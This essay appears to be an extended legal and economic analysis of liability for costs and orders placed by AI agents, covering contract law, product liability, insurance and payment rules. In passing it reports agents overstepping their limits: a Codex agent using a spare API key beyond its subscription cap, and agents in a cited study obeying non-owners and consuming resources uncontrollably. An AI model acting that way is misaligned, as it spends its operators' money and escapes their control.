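A contract obliges an operator to pay for an agent's orders only if the law treats those orders as the operator's own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, written in 1999, treats them that way, and every US state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Under the Act, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal or knew about it.

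The Act's official commentary treats such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. In one example, a firm's computer orders goods when it receives stock figures within a set range, and the order is the firm's, just as if an employee had typed it. The commentary also accepts codes and cryptographic keys as evidence of who placed an order, so the customer whose Codex agent found a spare API key would have struggled to deny that the requests were theirs.

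The United Nations body for trade law reached a similar rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force until a national parliament adopts it. The official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) explains that the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action to a person. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent this attribution.

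Holding operators to the orders their programs place is a sensible starting point. A seller usually can't tell whether the person behind a program wants what it ordered, while the operator chose the program and could have restricted it. If operators could disown any order they regretted, they would keep the profitable orders and return the rest.

### Mistakes and unexpected orders

The US Act lets an individual cancel an order made by mistake while dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must promptly report the mistake, return or destroy whatever arrived, and have gained no benefit from it. Sellers can't remove this right by contract, but they can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen, which costs very little.

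The rule offers almost no help to the operator of a runaway agent, because it covers errors made by people, not programs. Even someone who mistakenly typed a budget of $5,000 instead of $50 might be unable to use it once the agent had run, because the commentary counts mere access to information as a benefit, and the model's replies are information even if they are useless. A confirmation screen is also a weak safeguard if the operator's agent can click it.

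Another part of the Act is more promising because it lets an operator cancel a mistaken order if the seller skipped an agreed check that would have caught the mistake. Suppose the two agree that every order above $500 needs a code from the operator's phone. If the agent garbles a $50 order into a $5,000 one and the seller's system skips the check, the operator can cancel. The commentary's justification is that the party who skipped the check could best have avoided the problem, which is close to Calabresi's test. But the parties have to agree on the check beforehand, and standard terms for model access rarely include one.

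Virginia has a separate defence for consumers. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic error; consumer defenses* covers an error in a message that a consumer created using a computer system, if there was no reasonable way to detect and correct the error. It might also cover a message written by the consumer's own agent, though a seller would surely dispute that.

The UN model law deals with surprises more directly, in an article that countries may leave out. A party can't rely on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. The firm that ran up $20,000 in charges over a weekend could make a decent argument here. By setting a $10,000 cap, it told the seller how much it expected to spend. The seller would answer that everyone who runs agents knows they can loop. The firm could reply that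 it expected the cap to hold, whatever the agent did.

The article applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so sellers could still exclude it in the standard terms they write. It also does not specify what the firm owes for computing it has already used.

The argument is harder for an operator whose agent was misdirected by an outsider. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some used resources uncontrollably. The UN guide lists third-party interference as one cause of an unexpected action. But a model provider that sees only ordinary-looking requests has no reason to know that the operator didn't expect them.

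European rules are still unsettled. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to use the UN text or issue voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft voluntary terms for businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

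### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known court decision on a contract made by malfunctioning software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed its own offers. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange ran out of normal offers.

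B2C2, another trading firm, used software that needed a price even when the market was empty, so its programmer had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. When the exchange's software wrongly classified two customers as unable to repay their loans, it closed their positions by buying ether at the best available price, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

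Quoine reversed the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract, which described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine had argued that the trades were void because the customers were mistaken and B2C2 knew or should have known this. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority considered the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the code until the contract was made. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, and had acted to exploit that. B2C2's programmer had wanted to keep the software running, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed a court to undo a trade if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error.

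The majority's reasoning relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. An AI agent may place an order that its programmer never considered, so a court can learn less about the order from what the programmer intended. The majority did allow for knowledge gained after the programs were written. If a seller's staff noticed a customer's agent looping and let it continue in order to collect the fees, the customer would have a much stronger case.

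The doctrine of mistake still fits most bills from runaway agents poorly, because the operator is wrong about the value of the work, not about a term of the contract. The customers in Singapore paid an absurd price, whereas the operator of a stuck agent pays the correct price for thousands of useless calls.

Under Calabresi's test, Quoine should have borne this loss because it could have checked its own program after changing the passwords, or rejected trades at prices far from the market's. The court did hold Quoine liable, but it based that result on the contract, and a clause clearly allowing Quoine to cancel abnormal trades could have reversed it.

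### Recovering the money from the developer

An operator who has to pay the seller may want to recover the money from whoever built the faulty agent. UNCITRAL leaves that claim to other law. The developer's contract may cap its liability, and an operator who downloaded free software may have no useful contract. Product liability seems to avoid both problems, since it doesn't depend on a contract or on proof of carelessness.

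The EU has just extended product liability to software. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product even if customers only access it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The new rules apply to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. They protect only natural persons, not companies, and pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself.

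The examples below assume that a defect in an agent caused each loss.

| Loss | Can the directive cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's €5,000 bill for model use | No | Pure economic loss |
| €800 to recover a hobbyist's deleted family photos | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| The same photos, restored free from a backup | No | No material loss |
| A freelancer's deleted client files | No | Data used for professional purposes |
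| A company's deleted order records | No | The victim is not a natural person |

A runaway bill therefore falls outside the directive, even when nobody disputes that the agent was defective. The directive also exempts free software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, such as the open-source projects in which Hou and colleagues found loops. A company that builds the same code into a commercial product can be liable, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

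US law reaches much the same result through the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that buyers of ship turbines that had damaged only themselves could seek a remedy only in contract, because they could have bargained for a warranty. State courts apply versions of this rule to many defective products. An operator who lost only money will usually have to rely on the contract.

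The reasoning works for a shipping company buying turbines, but it works badly for someone who downloads a free agent and pays a different company for its model calls. That person never bargained with the programmer who left out the limit, and the model provider sold exactly what the agent requested. There is still reason to protect the programmer, since volunteers who were liable for every user's bill might stop publishing code, and an operator can set a budget for much less than it would cost a volunteer to insure thousands of strangers.

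Bad advice can be an exception. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about a refund. The passenger's loss, about C$650, was purely financial, and the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The Claude customer whose $1,800 bill came after advice from Anthropic's guide agent could make a similar argument, but Anthropic's terms would be part of the dispute, and a US court would not have to follow a Canadian tribunal.

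The EU also considered making ordinary fault-based claims easier to prove. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. National law would still have determined which losses could be compensated. French law, for example, allows claims for pure economic loss more readily than German law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so operators still have to find the evidence themselves.

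### Unfair terms for consumers and small firms

Consumers can sometimes challenge the contract instead. Under EU law, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. Courts don't normally review the price itself if the seller stated it clearly. A consumer therefore couldn't argue that $3 per million tokens was too much, but might successfully challenge a clause that makes customers pay for charges above a spending cap when the cap fails.

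EU consumers can also ask for a repair, and then in many cases a price reduction, if a digital service doesn't match its description. A spending cap that is advertised as a cut-off but only sends an email would be a fairly clear mismatch. A warning that the cap may take ten minutes to work would weaken the claim for charges during those ten minutes, but not for charges after that.

Small firms get less help in most places. Australia is an exception, since its rules on unfair standard terms cover businesses with fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in annual turnover. Jesse Davies, the consultant whose forgotten app ran up A$25,672 in Gemini charges, might have qualified, but would still have had to show that a term was unfair, not just that the bill was a shock.

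US courts can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" contract term, usually one that is both very harsh and the result of unfair surprise or pressure. Business customers seldom persuade a court that a term is unconscionable.

### Claims by outsiders

An outsider has not signed these contracts and so has not accepted their limits. The outsider would usually claim negligence, which requires showing that somebody failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that an operator may be negligent in selecting an unsuitable agent or in failing to supervise it. The DN42 operator gave an agent full access to a cloud account and then left it alone for a day, which would be a natural example of failing to supervise if the scan had damaged somebody's network.

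California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously. They may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another party was at fault. Neither an operator nor a vendor can therefore escape liability by blaming the agent's autonomy, but the law doesn't decide which of them should pay.

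Even under AB 316, courts will not compensate every loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. A website owner who pays $5,000 for bandwidth because of someone else's agent faces the same difficulty, since that loss is also purely financial.

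The site might instead claim that the agent interfered with its computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court rejected such a claim over mass emails to Intel's employees because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. A site would probably meet that test if an agent knocked it offline, but might not if the agent only added to its bandwidth bill. The law may therefore help least with the external costs that are easiest to measure.

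The outsider also has to find someone to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household agent that creates 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents to speed up an internet connection. The home ends up connected to a defence contractor's network, and nobody can work out which agent was responsible. The paper proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and people would own. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners.

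A register like that would have helped Read the Docs identify a careless crawler's owner more quickly. It would be less useful against an A-corp that owned only a few dollars of computing credit, unless its owners also had to pay. Arbel and colleagues would allow claims against owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December 2026 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability rule would probably not cover the charges an operator runs up when its own agent fails to stop, because the operator is the developer's customer, not a third party.

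### The EU's stop requirement

The EU's AI Act requires a stop control in advance for systems it classifies as high-risk, rather than relying on liability to encourage one. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

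The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to delay it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The stop-button requirement would cover few of the agents in the earlier cases, since repairing code or scanning a hobby network is not normally a high-risk use. Even where it applies, a stop button helps only if somebody is watching, and the DN42 operator was not. The requirement is better suited to an agent that rejects job applicants, because a supervisor may notice strange decisions long before anyone notices a bill.

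### When the operator cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit deters judgment-proof operators less because they can lose only what they own. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that how much less depends on the liability rule. Strict liability makes injurers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, while negligence makes them pay only if they were careless.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage to outsiders, and a control costing $300 a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The control is well worth having because it prevents $1,500 of expected harm a year. A judgment-proof operator, who could not pay the full damages, would benefit much less from it.

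| Operator's assets | Yearly saving from the control, strict liability | Yearly saving from the control, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $150 | $200 |
| $16,000 | $240 | $320 |
| $25,000 | $375 | $500 |

Under strict liability, the control reduces an operator's chance of losing everything from 2% to 0.5%. Under negligence, it removes that chance because a careful operator owes nothing. An operator therefore buys the control if its assets exceed $20,000 under strict liability or $15,000 under negligence. However, negligence leaves victims of a careful operator with no compensation. It also works only if courts can determine what counts as careful operation of an agent, which is far from settled.

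Compulsory insurance could restore the missing incentive. An insurer that covered the full $100,000 would need to charge at least $2,000 a year to an operator without the control and $500 to one with it. An operator would therefore save $1,500 in premiums by spending $300 on the control. An operator who valued the agent at less than the combined $800 a year would stop using it, which is the right result if the agent causes strangers $500 of expected harm a year.

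But the insurer has to be able to check the control. If it can't, it must charge everyone the same, and a fully insured operator has no financial reason to buy the control or keep it switched on. Insurance would then make things worse in the case of an operator with $25,000, who would have bought the control if uninsured. Insurers could check agents more easily than drivers, because they could require a budget enforced by the model provider and ask for the logs.

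The other main answer is to make the provider pay whatever the operator can't. With 10,000 operators who each own $10,000, the provider could expect 200 accidents a year and a shortfall of $90,000 on each, or $18 million in total. The control would reduce that to $4.5 million and cost $3 million, so the provider would insist on it. Careful customers would pay somewhat higher prices to cover the rest. The weak point is an operator who runs a downloaded model on a private machine, where no provider can require any controls.

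### What insurers cover in late 2026

Some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies, while others are selling separate cover for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Narrower versions apply to particular parts of a policy. Each insurer decides whether to use them, so a business has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered.

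These exclusions make little difference to runaway charges, which general liability policies don't normally cover anyway. Such policies pay when someone else claims compensation for certain kinds of harm, whereas an operator's bill from a model provider is a debt for a service. Some cyber policies pay for computing charges run up by an intruder, which might have helped customers whose keys were stolen, but an agent using its operator's own account is not an intruder.

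The specialised products come closer, though they mainly cover other losses.

| Insurer or scheme | What it offers | Would it pay an operator's runaway bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Backs an AI vendor's promise that its system will reach a set level of performance | Only if the promise covered spending |
| Armilla | Covers claims that arise when an AI system makes errors or performs poorly | Not usually, unless the bill led to a covered claim |
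| AIUC | Audits agents against its AIUC-1 standard and arranges insurance linked to it | Only if the policy included it |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has gone furthest in connecting insurance to the design of agents. Its standard covers security, safety and reliability, including controls on what an agent can do with its tools. An underwriter can check an agent against the standard, but a run budget is only one of many things that affect the risk. Insurers negotiate these policies individually. A stop control may well lower a particular quote, but insurers appear not to have published a discount for one, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

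Insurers could plausibly offer a policy for runaway charges. One buyer might be a vendor that gets its model access from another company and promises to refund every runaway charge. With the opening example's figures, a control would cut the vendor's yearly refunds from $1 million to $250,000. An insurer that could verify the control could charge up to $750,000 less for the policy, far more than the control's $200,000 cost. The insurer would need to define a runaway run precisely and limit its losses from faults that many agents share.

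### Liability along the supply chain

Kolt would divide liability among the companies that design, supply and use agents, according to how well each could have prevented the harm and how well each can pay for it afterwards. The first criterion is close to Calabresi's test, and the second addresses Shavell's problem of operators without money. Kolt prefers this approach to asking who was at fault, because each company could blame the agent's autonomy or another company's part in building it.

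Applying the ordinary law of human agents too literally would make that worse. An employer's liability for someone else's wrongdoing depends partly on how much control it had over that person, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. Kolt draws instead on the rule that people are liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising those who act for them. A similar rule for AI agents could make both a vendor that shipped a loop with no limit and an operator who left it running liable.

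Gabison and Xian see a case for making providers liable, since users often can't detect a defect or change how an agent works. The main objection, they note, is that a provider can't foresee everything its customers will do with an agent and may refuse to accept a risk it can't measure. They argue that once the law has made clear who is liable by default, providers and users should divide the risk by contract.

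That objection is strong for an agent that gives bad medical advice, where the harm depends heavily on the setting. It is weaker for one that fails to stop, because a provider can notice that an agent has passed its spending cap without knowing what the agent is for. Bargaining also doesn't protect outsiders or small customers on standard terms.

The usual requirement that a harm be foreseeable causes a similar difficulty, and Kolt doubts that it suits software whose behaviour is so hard to predict. A court could borrow from the Singapore majority, who expected a programmer to predict only the type of mistake, not the exact one. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would ask a hobby network for permission to scan 10³⁶ addresses, but an agent that keeps renting machines after it should have stopped is a familiar type of failure.

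Ability to pay is the more troubling half of Kolt's test. If the richest company always pays, operators have less reason to set a budget, and a model provider may end up paying for losses caused by loops that a vendor wrote. A court could reduce this problem by making the provider pay only what the vendor and operator can't, and by letting it recover the money from them if they later become able to pay.

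Kolt also warns about setting a higher standard of care for agents built for a particular field. People reasonably expect more from a specialised accounting agent than from a general one. But if the specialised agent therefore carries more liability, a large developer may sell only the general agent and leave accounting agents to small firms, which have less money to make them safe and to compensate victims.

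## Card fraud, cash machines and payments made by agents

People argued about machines that spend their money long before AI agents existed. Countries and card networks have different rules about who bears the loss when a cash machine debits the wrong account or a thief copies a card. How banks and shops responded to those rules is some of the best available evidence on whether moving a loss changes who tries to prevent it.

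### Phantom withdrawals in Britain and the United States

In the early 1990s, bank customers in Britain and the United States complained about cash withdrawals they had not made. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson compared how the banks responded. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks said their systems were never at fault, and told customers they were lying, mistaken, or the victims of a dishonest friend or relative.

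The American rule followed a court case, Judd v Citibank. Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals, and Citibank replied that she must have made them because its system could not be wrong. Only the bank had the logs, the software and the staff who understood them, and the judge held that Citibank's argument put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer, as Anderson recounts in *Liability and Computer Security*.

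British bankers predicted that a similar rule would bring an avalanche of false claims. In the United States, false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. British estimates of genuine errors kept rising. In 1992 a minister said errors affected at most two withdrawals a day, or about 730 a year. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the banks raised their figure to one in 34,000 withdrawals, which would be roughly 30,000 errors a year at a billion withdrawals. Anderson guessed one in 10,000.

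Refusing refunds also kept British banks from learning about their own faults. When bank employees stole cards and PINs, the withdrawals tended to be made near the victim's home, and the banks took this as evidence that customers had been careless. They kept no central record of complaints that might have suggested otherwise. One bank had a police constable prosecuted for attempted deception after the constable complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. The trial revealed that the bank had another 150 to 200 disputed transactions and had investigated none of them.

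Anderson found that British banks bought expensive special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software, even though American banks bore more of the losses. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the hardware mainly so they could cite it when they fought a claim. In cities with more crime, American banks installed cameras at cash machines, which could settle who had made a withdrawal.

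The usual explanation is that British banks had grown careless because the law protected them from the consequences. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, credits the economist Hal Varian with suggesting this in 2000. Anderson and Moore adopt this view in *The Economics of Information Security* and write that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud".

This comparison of two countries is not a controlled test, because their banks also differed in size, equipment and exposure to crime. Anderson and Moore give no fraud totals for either country, and without central records a British total would have been mostly guesswork. Anderson had also advised the customers who were suing the banks. The evidence is much stronger on how banks handled complaints than on how much fraud the American rule prevented.

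A case in Norway is closer to the failed spending caps at Google and OpenAI. A thief used stolen cards to take 18,000 kroner, though the cards' limits should have allowed only 11,000. The banks denied responsibility for the theft but refunded the extra 7,000 kroner without explanation, so the customer paid only the amount the limits should have allowed.

### The liability shift of October 2015

A later change in the United States took effect on a fixed date and applied only to counterfeit cards used in shops. Until then, the bank that issued the original card usually bore the loss. A chip makes a card much harder to copy because it generates a new code for each payment, but this protection requires both a card with a chip and a shop terminal that can read it.

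Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard put the loss from counterfeit fraud on whichever side, the shop or the issuing bank, had not adopted chips. From 1 October 2015, the shop paid if the card had a chip and the shop had no chip terminal. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the issuing bank still paid, according to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to install chip terminals.

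If a hypothetical shop takes $1 million a year on debit cards, and counterfeit cards account for nine cents of every $100, the expected loss is $900 a year. Before the liability shift, the bank bore that loss, so a $500 terminal would have saved the shop nothing. Afterwards, the shop bore it, so the terminal could pay for itself within a year.

| Measure | Before or at the shift | Later |
|---|---|---|
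| Share of in-person credit and debit payments that used a chip | Under 5% (2015) | Nearly 90% (2022) |
| US locations that accepted Visa chip cards | 392,000 (September 2015) | 3.7 million (June 2019) |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion (2015) | $2.91 billion (2016) |
| Remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.40 billion (2015) | $4.57 billion (2016) |
| Counterfeit debit fraud per $100, Visa-type networks | 9.0 cents (2015) | 9.1 cents (2021), 8.0 cents (2023) |
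| Counterfeit debit fraud per $100, PIN-based networks | 3.2 cents (2015) | 1.7 cents (2021), 2.2 cents (2023) |

Adoption clearly followed the rule, though the networks had announced it years earlier and many shops would eventually have replaced their terminals anyway. The effect on fraud is harder to judge. Visa (2019) reported that by March 2019, counterfeit losses had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded and by 62% across all shops. But the Kansas City Fed's debit figures for Visa-type networks, which include Mastercard and Discover, show that fraud fell until 2017 and had risen back by 2021. Visa counted dollars lost on its own cards, while the Fed measured fraud as a share of debit spending and had to estimate how much of that spending took place in person. Criminals had also got around the chip by copying the magnetic stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that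 the terminal would read the stripe instead.

*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimates that total card fraud rose from $7.08 billion to $7.48 billion in the first year. In-person fraud fell by $770 million, but remote fraud grew by $1.17 billion. In 2014, the post *EMV* on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper had warned that chip cards would not protect against online fraud.

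Some of that growth came from people buying more online, rather than from thieves moving out of shops. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, also found that online debit fraud had been rising as a share of spending since before the shift. The rate rose by more than two cents per $100 on Visa-type networks from 2013 to 2015, and by less than two cents over the next two years.

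The shift changed who bore the losses. In 2021, shops bore 7.9 cents of in-person fraud per $100 of debit spending on Visa-type networks, and issuers bore 4.3 cents. Cardholders' share rose to 2.5 cents, although the law protecting them had not changed. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, reports that this share rose again by 2023, for reasons that remain unclear.

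The rule also did not address fraud that a chip alone cannot stop. Many other countries combined chips with PINs, but American credit cards and Visa-type debit cards mostly relied on signatures, which the networks stopped requiring in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards nearly tripled on those networks between 2015 and 2021.

The 2015 rule is useful for agents mainly because it dealt with a precaution that both sides had to take. A spending cap is similar, since the provider has to build it and the operator has to choose an amount. A comparable rule would make the provider bear the loss if it offered no working cap, and the operator bear it if the operator left a working cap off. The online figures suggest a risk that losses will continue wherever the rule doesn't apply. In July, the Codex agent ran up charges on an API key that its subscription limit didn't cover, even though a stuck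 agent doesn't look for weak spots as a thief does.

### When the customer gave the agent the card

American consumers have strong protection against thieves. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50 of the thief's spending. After two days, the limit rises to $500. A customer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that lists it may have to pay for all unauthorised transfers made after that deadline.

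These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*12 C.F.R. Part 205*), a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer gained no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or password to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If you lend your card to a relative to buy milk and the relative buys a television, the bank can charge you for the television.

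*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to software. A consumer who gives an agent the means to pay is responsible for what it buys, even if the purchase falls outside its instructions, unless the bank had notice or broke its own security procedures. This resembles the contract rule that treats a program's orders as its user's own, and it has the same weakness as treating an API key as permission to spend.

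Consumers have more grounds to dispute credit card payments. The law treats a payment as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this probably covers an agent that does more than it was told to. But the law still lets consumers dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed.

### Forty coffee grinders

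Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy one $30 coffee grinder. The shop accepts each order, but its confirmation page fails to load, so the agent assumes the purchase failed and tries again. It places 40 orders for a total of $1,200.

| Situation | What the customer would probably owe |
|---|---|
| A thief placed the orders with a stolen debit card, and the customer reported it within two business days | $50 at most |
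| The customer had given the agent a debit card | $1,200 |
| The same, but the customer told the bank after the tenth order that the agent no longer had permission | $300 |
| The customer had given the agent a credit card and refuses 39 grinders | $30 plus return costs, if the dispute succeeds |

The right to withdraw permission helps only if the customer has time to use it. If an agent orders once a day, the customer has plenty of time to phone the bank, but an agent that orders every five seconds finishes in just over three minutes.

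The credit card's advantage depends on the customer having something to send back. The shop can resell 39 sealed grinders, so its loss is mainly postage and handling. If the agent had made 40 calls to a paid model, the provider would already have done the computing, and the customer would struggle to claim that the service was not delivered as agreed.

The case would be harder if the agent found the card details saved in a browser, because the customer never gave the agent those details for the job. The bank could argue that the customer had given the agent access to the browser, or had benefited by receiving the grinders.

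The shop and the agent vendor could each have prevented the loss easily. The shop could hold the second identical order for confirmation, though that would annoy a café owner who really wants 40 grinders. The vendor could make its agent check the customer's order history before trying again. The bank sees 40 payments to a real shop. The payments may look odd, but the bank can't tell from them what the customer asked for.

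3D Secure, an existing check against online card fraud, might also have stopped the agent. It can ask the cardholder for a one-time code or fingerprint. American shops generally bear the loss from online card fraud, but the issuer bears it if the shop uses 3D Secure. Few American shops have adopted it, perhaps because they fear losing customers at the extra step. If each order required a code from the customer's phone, the customer would learn about the loop when the agent tried to order a second grinder, provided the agent couldn't read the codes.

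### Signed limits on what an agent may buy

Several payment companies now offer ways to record what the customer authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules that shops, payment companies and agents can adopt. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* describes digitally signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the records as evidence in a dispute.

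A customer who is present can approve a finished basket. An agent working alone instead carries open mandates that the customer signed in advance. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, these set conditions such as which shops the agent may use and what it may buy. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, which checks it and releases the means to pay. The shop then checks that the purchase matches the checkout it created.

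A mandate's limits depend on its wording. A mandate for one grinder at up to $40 allows one purchase. One that allows grinders at up to $40 each, with no limit on the number, would permit all 40 orders, and the signature would prove that the customer had agreed to them. With a total limit of $100, the agent could buy three. If every item costs c and the total limit is M, the agent can buy at most M/c items, rounded down. An expiry date doesn't limit how much the agent can spend before that date.

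To enforce a total limit, someone also has to keep a running total. Each shop sees only its own orders, so the credential provider is the natural choice. The provider would also need a lock like Khan's, so that simultaneous orders couldn't all pass the check. The limit covers only purchases made under the mandate, so an agent that has spent its $100 can keep calling a model to decide what to do next, and those calls are billed separately.

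Visa and Mastercard have their own programmes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can link to a particular agent and restrict. The token helps the bank tell an agent from a thief and lets it block the agent without cancelling the card. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that both companies have also released tools for managing agent risk and are working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents.

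Customers may not give agents much freedom at first. Mastercard's digital chief, Pablo Fourez, expects customers to gain confidence through use, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). Sataua (2026) found in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers remain wary of letting an agent make the final decision. Having customers approve each purchase would stop the grinder loop, but it would be useless for an agent that has to make thousands of tiny payments.

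### Paying for each request

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced the x402 protocol for such payments in 2025. It is named after 402, a long-unused web code meaning "payment required". When an agent requests a page or some data, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent's software signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, such as one dollar), and sends the request again. The server has the payment checked and then supplies the data. The agent needs no account with the seller, and there is no monthly bill.

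This does not end a loop, because the agent can pay again on each pass. Each signed payment carries a unique number so that nobody can collect it twice, but an agent that requests the same data again signs a new payment with a new number. At one cent per request and ten requests a second, it would spend $360 an hour. As with any prepaid balance, the limit is the money in the agent's wallet. A $50 wallet would last eight minutes and 20 seconds at that rate, unless it refilled automatically.

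Paying per request makes a run budget easier to enforce. When the seller states a fixed price before each request, the agent's software can compare that price exactly with the remaining budget, without the large reserves that Khan's program needed for model calls. But someone still has to program that comparison and set the budget.

Payment through x402 also removes one of the seller's few financial reasons to worry about runaway agents. A seller that sends a monthly invoice may lose money when a customer cannot pay, whereas an x402 seller receives the money with each request. Stablecoin payments normally have no equivalent of a card dispute, so a customer who wants a refund has to ask the seller.

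### Who bears the loss when the records are clear

Signed records can show that an agent exceeded its instructions, but they don't settle who should pay. AP2's statement of principles describes the protocol as a source of evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. In *ADRP*, a proposal for handling disputes between agents, Stone (2026) stresses that a valid cryptographic proof doesn't show that the seller fulfilled the contract.

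Lawyers disagree about how secure the banks' position is. Goodwin considers disputes between customers and banks largely settled in the banks' favour. But Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under the same law. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, also says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agents. One difficulty is that the exclusion in Regulation E refers to a "person" who received the card, and software is not a person. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, or the company behind it as that person.

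If the bank itself supplied the agent, a customer could argue that the agent's mistakes should be treated like those of the bank's employees. Under the official comments in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, consumers owe nothing for mistaken transfers by a bank's employees.

Goodwin sees more risk in disputes between customers and the companies that run the agents, where the law is less settled. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Such a rule would give the vendor in the grinder example a direct reason to check for duplicate orders.

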